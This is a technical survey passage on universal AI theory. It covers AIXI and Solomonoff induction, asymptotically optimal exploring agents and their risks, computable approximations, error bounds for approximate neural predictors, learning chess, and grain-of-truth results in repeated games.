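The classes Hutter lists include bandit problems, repeated games, environments made of independent episodes, and ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The process is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other, so no action can trap the agent. In repeated games, a bad move can spoil the current game but not the next one. The heaven-or-hell class has no self-optimising policy, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

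The lever example is also a bandit problem, but the agent with a short horizon never tries lever B. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns average reward as the agent's lifetime grows. An agent that expects to live for a million rounds and doesn't discount would try lever B at once.

The theorem assumes that the prior covers only environments in the class. AIXI's prior also includes environments with traps, which can deter it from exploring even when its actual environment is ergodic. In passive prediction, a universal learner that does not know the class incurs an extra loss of at most about the number of bits needed to describe the class. The dogmatic prior shows that there is no such limit for an agent that does not know the class, and that it can permanently lose nearly all the achievable reward.

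### Agents that keep exploring

Several agents avoid the problem by exploring more than a Bayes-optimal agent would. Their guarantees come in two strengths. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

$$V_\mu^*(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})\to 0$$

with probability 1. Here $V_\mu^*(h_{<t})$ is the best value achievable after the history so far, and $V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})$ is the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over time tends to zero. A weakly optimal agent may go on making costly choices forever, provided they become rare enough.

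Thompson sampling is a weakly optimal method. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. The true environment's weight never tends to zero, so the agent keeps picking it from time to time and sees what the best policy would achieve. In the active code example with the class prior, the agent picks a code it hasn't yet ruled out and enters it. If it picks again after every round, it fails 511.5 times on average. If it keeps each choice for ten rounds, it enters each wrong code it picks ten times, which raises the average to 5,115. In other environments the agent needs these longer periods because the benefits of a good policy may appear only after many steps.

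An agent called BayesExp explores for a period whenever its expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. This gain is the expected divergence between its weights after exploring and its current weights. In the active code example, the first attempt has an expected information gain of about 0.011 bits, compared with one bit when the agent enters a single bit and learns whether it was right. If the total information in the prior is finite, the exploration periods become rarer over time, and the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal.

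Strong optimality requires randomness. A deterministic agent that stops exploring may miss something better. If it never stops, it is certain to give up some reward each time it begins to explore, so its value keeps falling below the best value. An agent that explores at random can do so infinitely often while the probability of exploring at any given step tends to zero. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) cites Lattimore and Hutter's result that, for any margin below 1/4, every deterministic agent, including AIXI, has some computable environment in which its value doesn't settle within that margin of the best value.

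Exploring with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ isn't enough either. Suppose the agent can learn something important only by exploring at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of these steps at which it explores is only 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so it may easily miss them all.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, gave the first agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, called Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length, and the more information it expects to gain from an expedition, the more likely it is to follow it. The proof assumes that the agent doesn't become ever more far-sighted, which holds if it discounts by a constant factor. It also needs a prior with finite total information, so the weights are proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K}$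 instead of $2^{-K}$.

The theorem does not show how quickly Inq learns. At each step of an $m$-step expedition, the agent decides afresh whether to continue, and continues with probability at most $1/(m^2(m+1))$. For a ten-step expedition this is 1/1,100, so the chance of deciding to continue ten times in a row is at most about one in $10^{30}$. These low probabilities prevent long expeditions from repeatedly reducing the value of the agent's policy. The authors left bounds on regret, even for ergodic environments, to future work.

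*A Model-Free Universal AI* proposes an agent that predicts the total reward that would follow each available action, rather than modeling its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, and explores with a fixed probability. Its guarantee is a form of strong optimality relaxed to allow a small permanent shortfall. The guarantee assumes that the true relationship between actions and rewards is among the hypotheses the agent's predictor considers.

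### What exploration can cost

An agent that must succeed in every computable environment has to keep trying everything. Whatever it has seen, some computable environment fits that history and gives near-maximal rewards after an action the agent has been avoiding. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent must eventually take the action, which can be fatal if its actual environment is dangerous.

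Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a general version of this claim. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any given event, such as the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that after some time the agent has no recognisable opportunity to cause the event with more than a negligible probability. The theorem assumes that the true environment does not offer near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent that received them would have nothing to gain from exploring. According to the paper, the result holds for all known asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

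For example, suppose an agent can repeatedly take an action that destroys it with probability 1/1,000. Its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is less than one in 20,000, and an agent that keeps exploring never stops trying the action. It can avoid destruction only by losing the ability to reach the danger, which the authors call incapacitation. They argue that this is a serious loss for an agent in the real world, where many useful objects can also cause harm.

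A destroyed agent still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from its position. Most research on learning agents avoids this issue by assuming that the environment is ergodic. Cohen and colleagues think this assumption may have misled researchers about how agents should explore in dangerous environments, because it rules out the failures that matter there.

An agent called Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor. When the expected information gain is high, Mentee is more likely to let the mentor choose the next action. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. In a simple environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. But Mentee may never discover a better policy if the mentor wouldn't have explored it.

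## Allowing for limited computation and approximate predictors

The bounds so far assume a learner that can average over every computable environment exactly, which no computer can do. Hutter illustrates the problem with an agent that has to decrypt messages encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose public key is the product of two large primes. The decryption rule has a short description (factor the key, then apply a simple formula), so AIXI needs very little data to learn it. But factoring a large key takes impractically long. A learner that runs on a real machine has to leave out slow programs, such as the one that factors the key, or approximate the average in some other way, and either choice changes the bounds.

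### How far M and AIXI are from computable

A program can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those whose output begins with x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how much is still missing. Predictions are ratios of two such totals, so they can move in either direction as the computation continues. Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that Solomonoff's predictor is therefore only limit computable, which means that some program produces answers that converge to the right one, with no guarantee that each answer is closer than the last.

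AIXI is even harder to compute, and Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that its usual form, with an unlimited, discounted future, isn't even limit computable. One obstacle is that two actions may be tied. If their estimated values agree to ten decimal places, the true values may be equal or may differ in the eleventh, and no finite computation settles which. Another is that the usual definition of value counts only futures in which the percepts never stop. Leike and Hutter avoid both problems by defining value recursively and accepting any action whose value is within ε of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable, but this doesn't limit how long it takes to find a good action.

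### Restricting program length and running time

The simplest remedy is to keep only the programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps per cycle. If the true environment is among them and its program is $k$ bits long, its weight is about $2^{-k}$, so the bounds on prediction error still hold. Hutter calculates that choosing an action this way takes about $2^l$ times as long as a brute-force search of all possible futures in a known environment. In chess, this agent would be at least as good as a brute-force player with $t$ steps per move, but such a player plays very badly.

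Hutter's AIXItl searches over policies instead. Each candidate is a program that prints an action in every cycle, together with an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. An inflated estimate could make a bad program look like the best one. AIXItl therefore admits only programs with a formal proof that their estimates never exceed their expected reward under the universal mixture. The algorithm works as follows:

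1. Before the first cycle, generate every string of a chosen length $l_P$, check which ones are valid proofs of this kind, and keep the programs they refer to, except those longer than $l$ bits.
2. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history for up to $t$ steps. If a program doesn't finish in time, set its estimate to zero.
3. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.

There are about $2^l$ programs, so each cycle takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps. For $l=100$, about the length of a dozen typed characters, that is $10^{30}$ programs. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run each of them for a single step. The search for proofs happens only once, but it takes on the order of $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, which is typically even more because the proofs are much longer than the programs.

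AIXItl's estimate in every cycle is at least as high as that of any admissible program within the limits. This guarantee doesn't cover a good program whose estimates are too hard to prove. Hutter also points out that one program may be unable to continue another's plan, as a chess player may struggle to take over a stranger's position. Switching programs between games should cause no trouble. The theorem doesn't limit the number of trials AIXItl needs. AIXItl's estimates are relative to the universal mixture, so a dogmatic prior can mislead it as it misleads AIXI. Agents that people have run usually give up universality, for example by averaging only over context trees, which predict from the last few symbols.

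### Speed priors

A fixed time limit excludes slower programs completely. A speed prior, an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2002, reduces their weight gradually. In a simple version, a program of $\ell$ bits that needs $T(n)$ steps to print the first $n$ symbols contributes

$$\frac{2^{-\ell}}{T(n)}$$

to the probability of those symbols, instead of $2^{-\ell}$. This makes the mixture computable. After running every program for a million steps, one knows that all the slower programs together can add at most one in a million, because their original weights sum to at most 1.

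The halving argument still works, but the surviving weight of the true program now shrinks as its running time grows. In a deterministic environment, the learner makes at most

$$\ell+\log_2 T(n)$$

mistakes in the first $n$ predictions. Suppose a 300-bit program takes a trillion steps to print the first million symbols. The learner then makes at most 340 mistakes on them, compared with 300 under the universal prior. If the running time grows like $n^2$, the extra term is $2\log_2 n$, which has no upper limit but grows very slowly. If the running time doubles with every symbol, the extra term is $n$, and the bound allows a mistake on every symbol. A speed prior therefore keeps a useful bound for environments that a computer can simulate quickly and loses it for very slow ones.

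### Predicting from the single shortest program

Another way to simplify the mixture is to keep only the shortest program that fits the data, which is an idealised form of the statistical method of minimum description length. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity*, studies a predictor that gives each continuation a score of $2^{-Km}$, where $Km$ is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with the data followed by that continuation. Dividing by the score of the data alone gives the predicted "probability", although these values can add up to more than 1.

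For a computable sequence, the predictor gives the true next symbol a value below 1 at most $Km$ times, where $Km$ is now the length of the shortest program for the whole sequence. M's value for the true symbol, by contrast, never quite reaches 1. However, the predictor may also give a wrong symbol a value of 1, and Hutter's general bound on the total value of wrong symbols is $2^{Km}$.

His example uses a machine built around a chosen number $s$. One $s$-bit program prints zeros forever. All but one of the other $s$-bit programs print some number of zeros and then ones forever, with a different number for each program. The remaining $s$-bit string is a prefix for running the programs of an ordinary universal machine, so the new machine is also universal. If the true sequence is all zeros, then at each of the first $2^s-2$ steps, one $s$-bit program switches to ones at exactly that step.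 It is as short as the program that never switches, so the two tie, and a predictor that breaks ties in favour of 1 is wrong at each of these steps.

The full mixture counts the programs instead. At step $t$, one $s$-bit program predicts a 1, while all the others that still fit the data predict a 0. The probability of a 1 is about $1/(2^s-t)$, so these probabilities sum to about $s\ln 2$. For $s=64$, the single-program predictor can make about $1.8\times10^{19}$ mistakes, while the mixture's errors add up to about 44. The example needs an unusual machine, but a prefix of only 64 bits connects that machine to an ordinary one. Hutter doesn't suggest that the method fails on sequences that occur in practice.

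In random environments, the single-program predictor may never converge. All its values are powers of 1/2, so if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, its closest possible prediction is 1/2. Rescaling the values for heads and tails to sum to 1 allows predictions such as 2/3, but not 0.6. The mixture isn't restricted to these values because it averages over many programs.

### Whether computable approximations agree

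Neth argues that two standard defenses of Solomonoff's theory don't work together, because computable approximations to M need not converge to one another. The first defense is that, although M depends on the reference machine, any two universal mixtures almost surely converge to the same predictions as data accumulate. The second is that, although M is uncomputable, computable approximations exist.

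The argument uses a construction by Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence whose next bit is always the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. This sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and print the bit chosen by this rule. But the predictor never gives the true next bit a probability above 1/2, however many bits it has seen. The construction doesn't apply to M only because no program can compute M's predictions.

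A different approximation may learn that sequence easily. For example, suppose one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss, and another gives half its weight to the fair coin and half to the sequence of all zeros. After twenty zeros, the first still gives the next zero a probability of 1/2, while the second gives it more than 99.9999%. Seeing more zeros will never bring their predictions closer. Neth cites a theorem of Nielsen and Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two priors ending in maximal disagreement.

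A referee objected that someone could adopt M itself as a prior and use the approximations only as tools for calculating it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since such an agent seems able to act only on computable probabilities. Another response is to accept only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero. According to Neth, these approximations would all rule out some computable sequence in advance, which a universal prior was supposed to avoid.

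Someone who only cares about a narrow class may accept that drawback. If two approximations give the code 1011001110 positive weight, both will learn it, each with a total log loss of at most $\log_2(1/w)$, where $w$ is the weight it gives the code. There are also limits on which sequences a speed prior can fail to predict. It loses at least about one bit per symbol on its own Putnam sequence, so by the bound above, any program that prints this sequence must take a time that roughly doubles with each symbol. Neth's dilemma remains a serious problem for anyone who wants a computable prior that assumes nothing beyond computability.

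### Networks trained on random programs

One can train a neural network to imitate a mixture instead of computing the mixture directly. Grau-Moya and colleagues did this by training on the output of random programs with limited length and running time. The network's parameters are fixed after training, so it adapts to a new sequence only through the symbols it has already received.

Training a network to minimise average log loss moves its predictions towards those of the mixture ξ. Suppose each training sequence comes from an environment drawn according to the weights $w$. The average log loss of any predictor ρ then exceeds that of ξ by the divergence between ξ and ρ over the whole sequence. This divergence is zero only if ρ makes the same predictions as ξ, so a perfectly trained network would predict as ξ does. Relaxing the limits on the programs, while using larger networks and more data,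 would bring the mixture closer to Solomonoff's M. Li and Teng describe the performance of such networks as strong, but some divergence remains because real networks have limited capacity and training is imperfect.

Li and Teng use η for the upper limit on this divergence, measured in bits. The divergence covers the whole sequence, so small errors add up. A network that loses an extra 0.001 bits per symbol has a divergence of about 2 bits after 2,000 symbols.

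### The error of a nearly perfect predictor

Let $S(\mu,\rho)$ be the total expected squared error of ρ in the environment μ, as in Solomonoff's theorem. For the exact mixture it is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. Li and Teng prove that a predictor within η bits of the mixture satisfies

$$S(\mu,\rho)\le\frac{e\ln2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

The factor in front is about 1.1. The important change is the term $\eta/w_\mu$, which depends on the weight itself instead of on its logarithm. With the universal prior, this term is about $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$.

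For an environment with a weight of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, the exact mixture's total error is at most 13.9. With a shortfall of η = 0.01, a hundredth of a bit over the entire future, the term $\eta/w_\mu$ is about 10,486, and the limit rises to about 11,500, more than 800 times the limit for the exact mixture.

Li and Teng show that an error of this size can occur by constructing a predictor that has it. They use a beginning that is rare under the mixture but certain in the true environment. Suppose the true environment is deterministic and its first symbols form a string $y$ to which the mixture gives a probability of $2^{-20}$. The new predictor copies the mixture everywhere except after $y$, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next 10,485 steps. Each altered prediction adds at most one bit of divergence, but only when the sequence begins with $y$, which has a probability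 of about one in a million under the mixture, so the total is less than 0.01 bits. In the true environment, $y$ always occurs, so each altered prediction adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of about 5,240.

Li and Teng prove that infinitely many environments allow an error of order $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$ for the universal mixture. In their examples, the environment prints a row of ones, a single zero, a patternless string as long as the row of ones, and then zeros forever. The part before the final zeros is so specific that the mixture gives it a probability close to the weight of the whole environment. After that part, an ideal learner would have almost nothing left to learn, but the approximate predictor can fail for a very long time.

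### Averages and shifted priors

Failures like this have almost no effect on the average over the prior. Li and Teng prove that

$$\sum_\mu w_\mu\big(S(\mu,\rho)-S(\mu,\xi)\big)\le\eta\ln2.$$

After any history, the mixture's prediction is the weighted mean of the environments' predictions. The average squared distance from ρ to those predictions is therefore their variance around the mean plus the squared distance from ρ to the mean. The variance is the mixture's average error, and the squared distance from ρ to the mean totals at most $\eta\ln2$ over the whole sequence. For η = 0.01, the average extra error is at most 0.007. The example above is within this limit, because an error of 5,240 in an environment with a weight of one in a million adds only 0.005 to the average.

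A further theorem covers the range between the average and a single environment. Suppose someone tests the predictor on environments drawn with new weights $w'$, none of which is more than $C$ times the corresponding training weight, and let ξ′ be the mixture with the new weights. Then

$$\sum_\mu w'_\mu S(\mu,\rho)\le\sum_\mu w'_\mu S(\mu,\xi')+\ln2\left(\sqrt{\log_2C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2.$$

The two square roots correspond to two sources of error. One is the difference between the training mixture and ξ′, which contributes at most $\ln 2\cdot\log_2C$. The other is the difference between the predictor and the training mixture. This contributes at most $\eta\ln2$ in training but can contribute up to $C\eta\ln2$ in the test, because the test can visit any history at most $C$ times as often as training does. Combining the two bounds with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the formula.

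To test on one family of environments, we keep their relative weights and set all other weights to zero. $C$ is then 1 divided by the family's share of the training weight. The table gives the limit on the extra error compared with a mixture built for that family.

| Family's share of the training weight | Exact mixture | Predictor with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
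| $2^{-20}$ | 13.9 | 7,900 |
| $2^{-50}$ | 34.7 | 7.8 trillion |

If the family contains only one environment, this theorem gives a limit of 7,900, which is the same order of magnitude as the earlier theorem's 11,500. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, then checked and revised them.

### What this means for a narrow class

The last row of the table covers the 1,024 repeating codes with an assumed overhead of 50 bits. Each code then has a weight of about $2^{-60}$, for a total of about $2^{-50}$. Not knowing the class adds at most about 50 bits of log loss for an exact universal learner. In an approximate learner, the same 50 bits multiply the effect of every imperfection by $2^{50}$, so keeping the second term small would require η to be around $10^{-15}$ bits. Even a trillion training sequences would also have less than a 0.1% chance of including any of the codes.

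Changing the reference machine has a similar effect. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most $c$ bits, an exact mixture trained for one machine incurs only about $c$ extra bits of loss when the test environments follow the other's prior. Li and Teng find that an approximate predictor may also incur a term of order $4^c\eta$, where $4^c$ is about $10^{30}$ for $c=50$.

The remedy is to include more of the class in training. If 1% of the training sequences come from the codes and η is still 0.01, the limit on the extra error drops from 7.8 trillion to 8.9, however rare the codes were before. The same formula limits the average extra error on the original distribution to about 0.03. This calculation assumes that training on the new mixture reaches the same η, and someone must know the class to generate the additional sequences. Li and Teng also suggest dividing the training environments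 into categories and minimising the largest divergence in any category, so that a rare category counts as much as a common one.

Limited training data cause a separate problem. If a symbol never appears in the sample, a trained predictor may give it a probability of zero, which makes η infinite. Li and Teng show that the bound on average squared error still holds if one measures the approximation by its squared distance from the mixture instead. The contribution from limited data then shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences, but the theorem covers only test sequences of the same length as the training ones.

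All these limits cover the worst case, in which the predictor's errors fall on the chosen class. Ordinary training may spread the errors differently, but one can't tell from the average log loss where they fall, because the predictor that fails for 10,485 steps in a row scores within a hundredth of a bit of the ideal. To find out how well a trained network predicts in a narrow class, one has to test it on sequences from that class.

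## Estimating how many games it takes to learn a game

The rules of chess fit on a few pages, so a universal learner that only watched other people's games should make few errors about which moves are legal. An agent that has to play for itself, and finds out only at the end whether it has won, may need far more games, though nobody has proved how many.

### The opponent and the referee as the environment

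Hutter considers two-player games in which the players take turns, nothing depends on chance, and one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent's actions are its own moves, and its observations are the opponent's replies. A referee gives a reward of 0 after every move except the last, and then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. The opponent and the referee together form the environment μ, so the program for μ has to contain the rules, the scoring and the opponent's way of choosing moves.

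The opponent in this model plays perfectly, by minimax. Let $a_k$ be the agent's move in round $k$, $o_k$ the opponent's reply, and $V$ the result after $n$ rounds. The agent's minimax move is then

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\min_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_n}\min_{o_n}V(a_1o_1\dots a_no_n).$$

Each maximum is a choice by the agent, and each minimum is a choice by the opponent, who wants $V$ to be as low as possible. Hutter cites a proof that an agent also plays minimax if it already knows μ and plans at least to the end of the game. Such an agent has nothing to learn, so the proof gives no estimate of how many games learning takes.

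A perfect opponent adds little to K(μ), because once the rules are given, a few more lines of code can search every continuation to the end, and K(μ) doesn't depend on how long the search would run. A particular club player may add much more, since that player's habits could take many thousands of bits to describe. Hutter points out that an agent can do better than minimax against a fallible player by discovering and exploiting the player's weaknesses.

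Card games need a random environment because the deal changes from game to game and the agent doesn't see the other hands. The AIXI rule allows for both, but the minimax formula above doesn't.

Repeated games are among the classes in which a Bayes-optimal agent with a class prior approaches optimal play. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, proves this for games with episodes of equal length, in which each percept depends only on what has happened in the current episode. He turns such a game into a bandit problem by treating every possible sequence of the agent's moves in an episode as a single lever. Legg notes that guarantees of this kind don't specify how fast the agent learns, and the number of levers shows how weak they are. With 20 possible moves at each of 40 turns, there are $20^{40}$ levers, or about $10^{52}$. That many levers is enough only if the opponent always answers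 the same moves in the same way. If the replies vary, each lever has to be a complete plan that covers every possible reply, and there are vastly more plans than sequences.

### How AIXI might learn chess

Hutter also describes how he expects AIXI to learn chess without knowing any of the rules. He offers this as a "qualitative argument", and most of its steps are unproven.

At first the agent makes many illegal moves. Hutter argues that if an illegal move immediately loses the game, the agent will quickly learn which moves are legal, because the penalty directly follows the mistake. Knowing which moves are legal covers most of the rules. The bound on prediction errors partly supports Hutter's argument, but it doesn't limit how often the agent makes an illegal move and correctly predicts the loss.

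The agent then learns to delay defeat by recognising lost positions, then the positions that lead to them, and so on backwards. Hutter considers it quite an achievement to avoid checkmate for 20, 30 or 40 moves against a master. This step needs the extra assumption that the agent has a reason to prefer a late loss to an early one, either because it discounts future rewards or because longer games leave time for fewer losses in its lifetime. In the formal model all games have the same length, so without discounting a loss after 40 moves is as bad as a loss after four.

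At this stage the agent hasn't learned what counts as a win. Hutter suggests that it might win a few games by luck, or guess that the game is symmetrical and that checkmating the opponent will earn a reward. The universal prior gives this guess more weight because a program with one checkmate rule for both players is shorter than one with two separate rules. But the agent can win by luck only if its opponent makes mistakes. If chess is a draw with best play, the agent can never beat the perfect opponent of the formal model. It would then never experience a win, but it wouldn't need to, because a draw would be its best possible result.

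Once the agent knows all the rules, Hutter expects it to realise immediately that minimax is best and to beat every grandmaster from then on. This speed is possible only because AIXI has unlimited computation. The proof for a known environment covers this last step if the agent has also learned that its opponent plays perfectly.

No proof of the earlier steps could hold for every reference machine. Suppose a simple policy always draws against a weak opponent. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior can make AIXI expect permanent punishment if it plays any other way. AIXI would then draw forever against an opponent it could easily beat.

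Hutter expected that no other learner without extra information could learn a game faster than AIXI, and that good bounds on AIXI's rewards could be proved. He expected this because a series of games divides into independent episodes, but he didn't derive a bound. He called his discussion "rather informal" because playing games is nearly as complex as artificial intelligence in general, and said quantitative results are "difficult (but not impossible) to obtain".

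### How much a result can reveal

Even without a theorem about AIXI, one can calculate a minimum number of games for any learner. Suppose an agent has to find out which of $2^{1000}$ equally likely sets of rules applies, and the only information it receives is the result of each game. A game has three possible results, so $n$ games can produce at most $3^n$ different records. The agent can choose its moves in the light of earlier results, but this doesn't increase the number of possible records. To distinguish all the sets of rules, it needs at least one record for each:

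$$3^n\ge2^{1000},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{1000}{\log_2 3}\approx630.9.$$

The agent therefore needs at least 631 games. In other words, each result carries at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits.

A result carries this much only if the agent considers a win, a loss and a draw equally likely. A beginner almost always loses, and a loss that the agent expected tells it very little. If the agent wins with probability $p$ and otherwise loses, the average information in a result is

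$$H(p)=p\log_2\frac1p+(1-p)\log_2\frac1{1-p}.$$

For one win in a thousand games, this is about 0.0114 bits, and the agent needs about 88,000 games to collect 1,000 bits.

| Results | Bits per game | Games needed for 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Wins, losses and draws equally common | 1.58 | 631 |
| Half wins, half losses | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 win in 10, the rest losses | 0.47 | 2,100 |
| 1 win in 100, the rest losses | 0.081 | 12,400 |
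| 1 win in 1,000, the rest losses | 0.0114 | 88,000 |

An agent that improves will win more often and move out of the bottom row. Its early games provide the least information, so it learns especially slowly at first. If it eventually wins every game, the results will stop providing information, but it may not need any more by then.

Luck reduces the information further. Suppose that in two out of five card games, the deal reverses the result the agent's play would otherwise have earned. Even if wins and losses are equally common, each result carries at most $1-H(0.4)$, or about 0.029 bits, about the rules. The agent would need at least 34,000 games to collect 1,000 bits.

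These figures are all minimums. An agent that has to search by trial and error can need exponentially more attempts. For the active code example, the same calculation gives a minimum of ten rounds, but the agent fails 511.5 times on average.

The 1,000 bits are an assumption, like the 50-bit overhead in the code example. An agent may not need to know every rule to play well. For example, *en passant*, a special pawn capture, decides few games. If the agent could ignore 300 of the 1,000 bits, the minimum would fall from 631 games to 442. But to exploit a particular opponent, an agent has to learn that opponent's habits as well as the rules.

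A player normally sees much more than the result. Suppose the referee refuses illegal moves and lets the agent try again. If the agent always tries a move that it thinks has an even chance of being legal, each answer gives it one bit. With 40 attempts per game, it could collect 1,000 bits in 25 games. If an illegal move ends the game, as in Hutter's account, the same agent makes only two attempts per game on average. It then needs about 500 games to collect 1,000 bits, but the total number of attempts is still about 1,000.

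The opponent's moves also show what is legal. If the agent considers 30 replies equally likely, the actual reply carries about 4.9 bits, which adds up to nearly 200 bits over 40 moves. Much of this information may be about the opponent's preferences rather than the rules.

### Giving the agent more feedback

If an agent can't learn a game from results in a realistic time, Hutter recommends giving it more feedback. A teacher could mark each of its moves as good or bad. He suggests raising the standard as the agent improves, so that about half of its moves are marked good, because the marks then carry the most information, up to 40 bits in a game of 40 moves. A teacher who held a beginner to a master's standard and approved of only one move in a hundred would provide about 3.2 bits per game.

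The teacher could also show the agent good moves. Choosing one move out of 30 can convey 4.9 bits, so six games of 40 moves could convey 1,000 bits. The agent sees the right move whatever it would have played, as a passive learner does. If the teacher follows a fixed rule, the number of its moves that the agent fails to predict is at most about the complexity of the teacher and the game together. The agent can then imitate the teacher without an exponential search. To play better than the teacher, it has to work out better moves from the rules or discover them in its own games.

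Hutter's other suggestion is to start with simpler games that contain parts of the real one. In chess, the agent might begin with a king and rook against a lone king. It would win more often than in a full game, so each result would give it more information. Dividing a problem can also greatly shorten a search. Finding ten separate three-bit codes takes at most seven failed guesses each, or 70 in total, but finding a single 30-bit code can take more than a billion. But someone has to know how to divide the game, so part of the speedup comes from information the designer of the lessons already has.

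### Opponents who also learn

Legg's definition of a repeated game excludes opponents who remember earlier games, but the bounds on prediction errors still apply to them if they are computable programs. Such an opponent's program and the games it plays determine everything it learns. A 5,000-bit learning program therefore has the same complexity after a million games as before the first, however much it has improved.

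The difficulty arises when the opponent is as powerful as the agent. AIXI's hypotheses are computable environments, but AIXI itself isn't computable. If two AIXI agents play each other, neither is among the other's hypotheses, so guarantees that assume an agent has the true environment among its hypotheses don't apply.

Game theorists had already encountered this problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with beliefs about one another's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and always choose the best response to those beliefs. They proved that such players come to predict one another in a repeated game if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses of players who don't know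 which strategy in the class they face.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe a small class of strategies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects in every round. A player always scores more in the current round by defecting, but both players score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. Someone who is nearly certain that the other player will first defect in round 50 does best to start defecting in round 49. That strategy is also in the class, so the other player has already allowed for it.

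Larger classes are harder to construct because the players' beliefs depend on each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why one can't simply add a missing strategy. If player 1's best strategy is missing from player 2's hypotheses, adding it changes player 2's beliefs and therefore player 2's best strategy. The new strategy may be missing from player 1's hypotheses, and adding it there may change player 1's best strategy again. A solution needs a class that already contains the best responses of everyone who uses it.

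*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructed a large class of this kind with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that make random choices, including programs that consult the oracle. When asked whether a program will output a particular symbol with probability above $p$, the oracle answers yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, and it may answer randomly if the probability is exactly $p$.

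The random answers prevent contradictions. A program could query the oracle about which of two moves the program is more likely to make, then make the other. A definite answer would always be wrong. If the oracle gives each answer with equal probability, the program makes each move half the time, and the oracle isn't wrong. Players with the same oracle can therefore predict each other without an endless chain of simulations.

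The resulting class contains every computable strategy, a mixture over the whole class, and best responses to that mixture. This seems to conflict with several impossibility theorems, including one by John Nachbar. His theorem assumes that for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that only makes moves the random strategy would make with at least some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that the oracle class doesn't satisfy this assumption. They also argue that the 2016 work didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it focused on agents that use Thompson sampling instead of always choosing the best response.

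Their own theorem for known repeated games covers players who do choose the best response and who see one another's moves. For any margin ε, there is a round after which their play closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain more than ε by switching. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. If the players care mainly about the current round, they eventually show heads and tails about equally often and in an unpredictable order.

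Agents that don't know the game may stop exploring too soon, so Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, as Leike did in an earlier version of the result. For any computable game and any margin ε, the probability that each agent is playing within ε of its best response tends to 1. This holds even if the agents don't know at the start that they have opponents.

Neither theorem specifies a rate, either for when the required round will come in the first or for how quickly the probability approaches 1 in the second. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, but that doesn't provide a rate either. Both results also assume that all players use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this is hard to justify, although they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

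*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops an alternative to the oracle for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Two similar players have a shorter joint description than two unrelated ones, so the universal prior gives more weight to worlds in which the opponent resembles the agent. If one player takes 5,000 bits to describe, two unrelated players take about 10,000, but two copies take only slightly more than 5,000. These agents can also settle on different behaviour. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent cooperates because it treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do.

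The same work also cites a limit on total prediction loss in terms of $\log(1/w_\mu)$, which is the closest result to a rate. The limit applies here if the agent's class contains the true environment, including any opponents. For a game and a learning opponent that together take 5,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 5,000 bits of log loss. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the resulting convergence as very fast, but the limit does not determine when the errors occur or how many games the agent loses.

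## Checking the estimate against experiments with games

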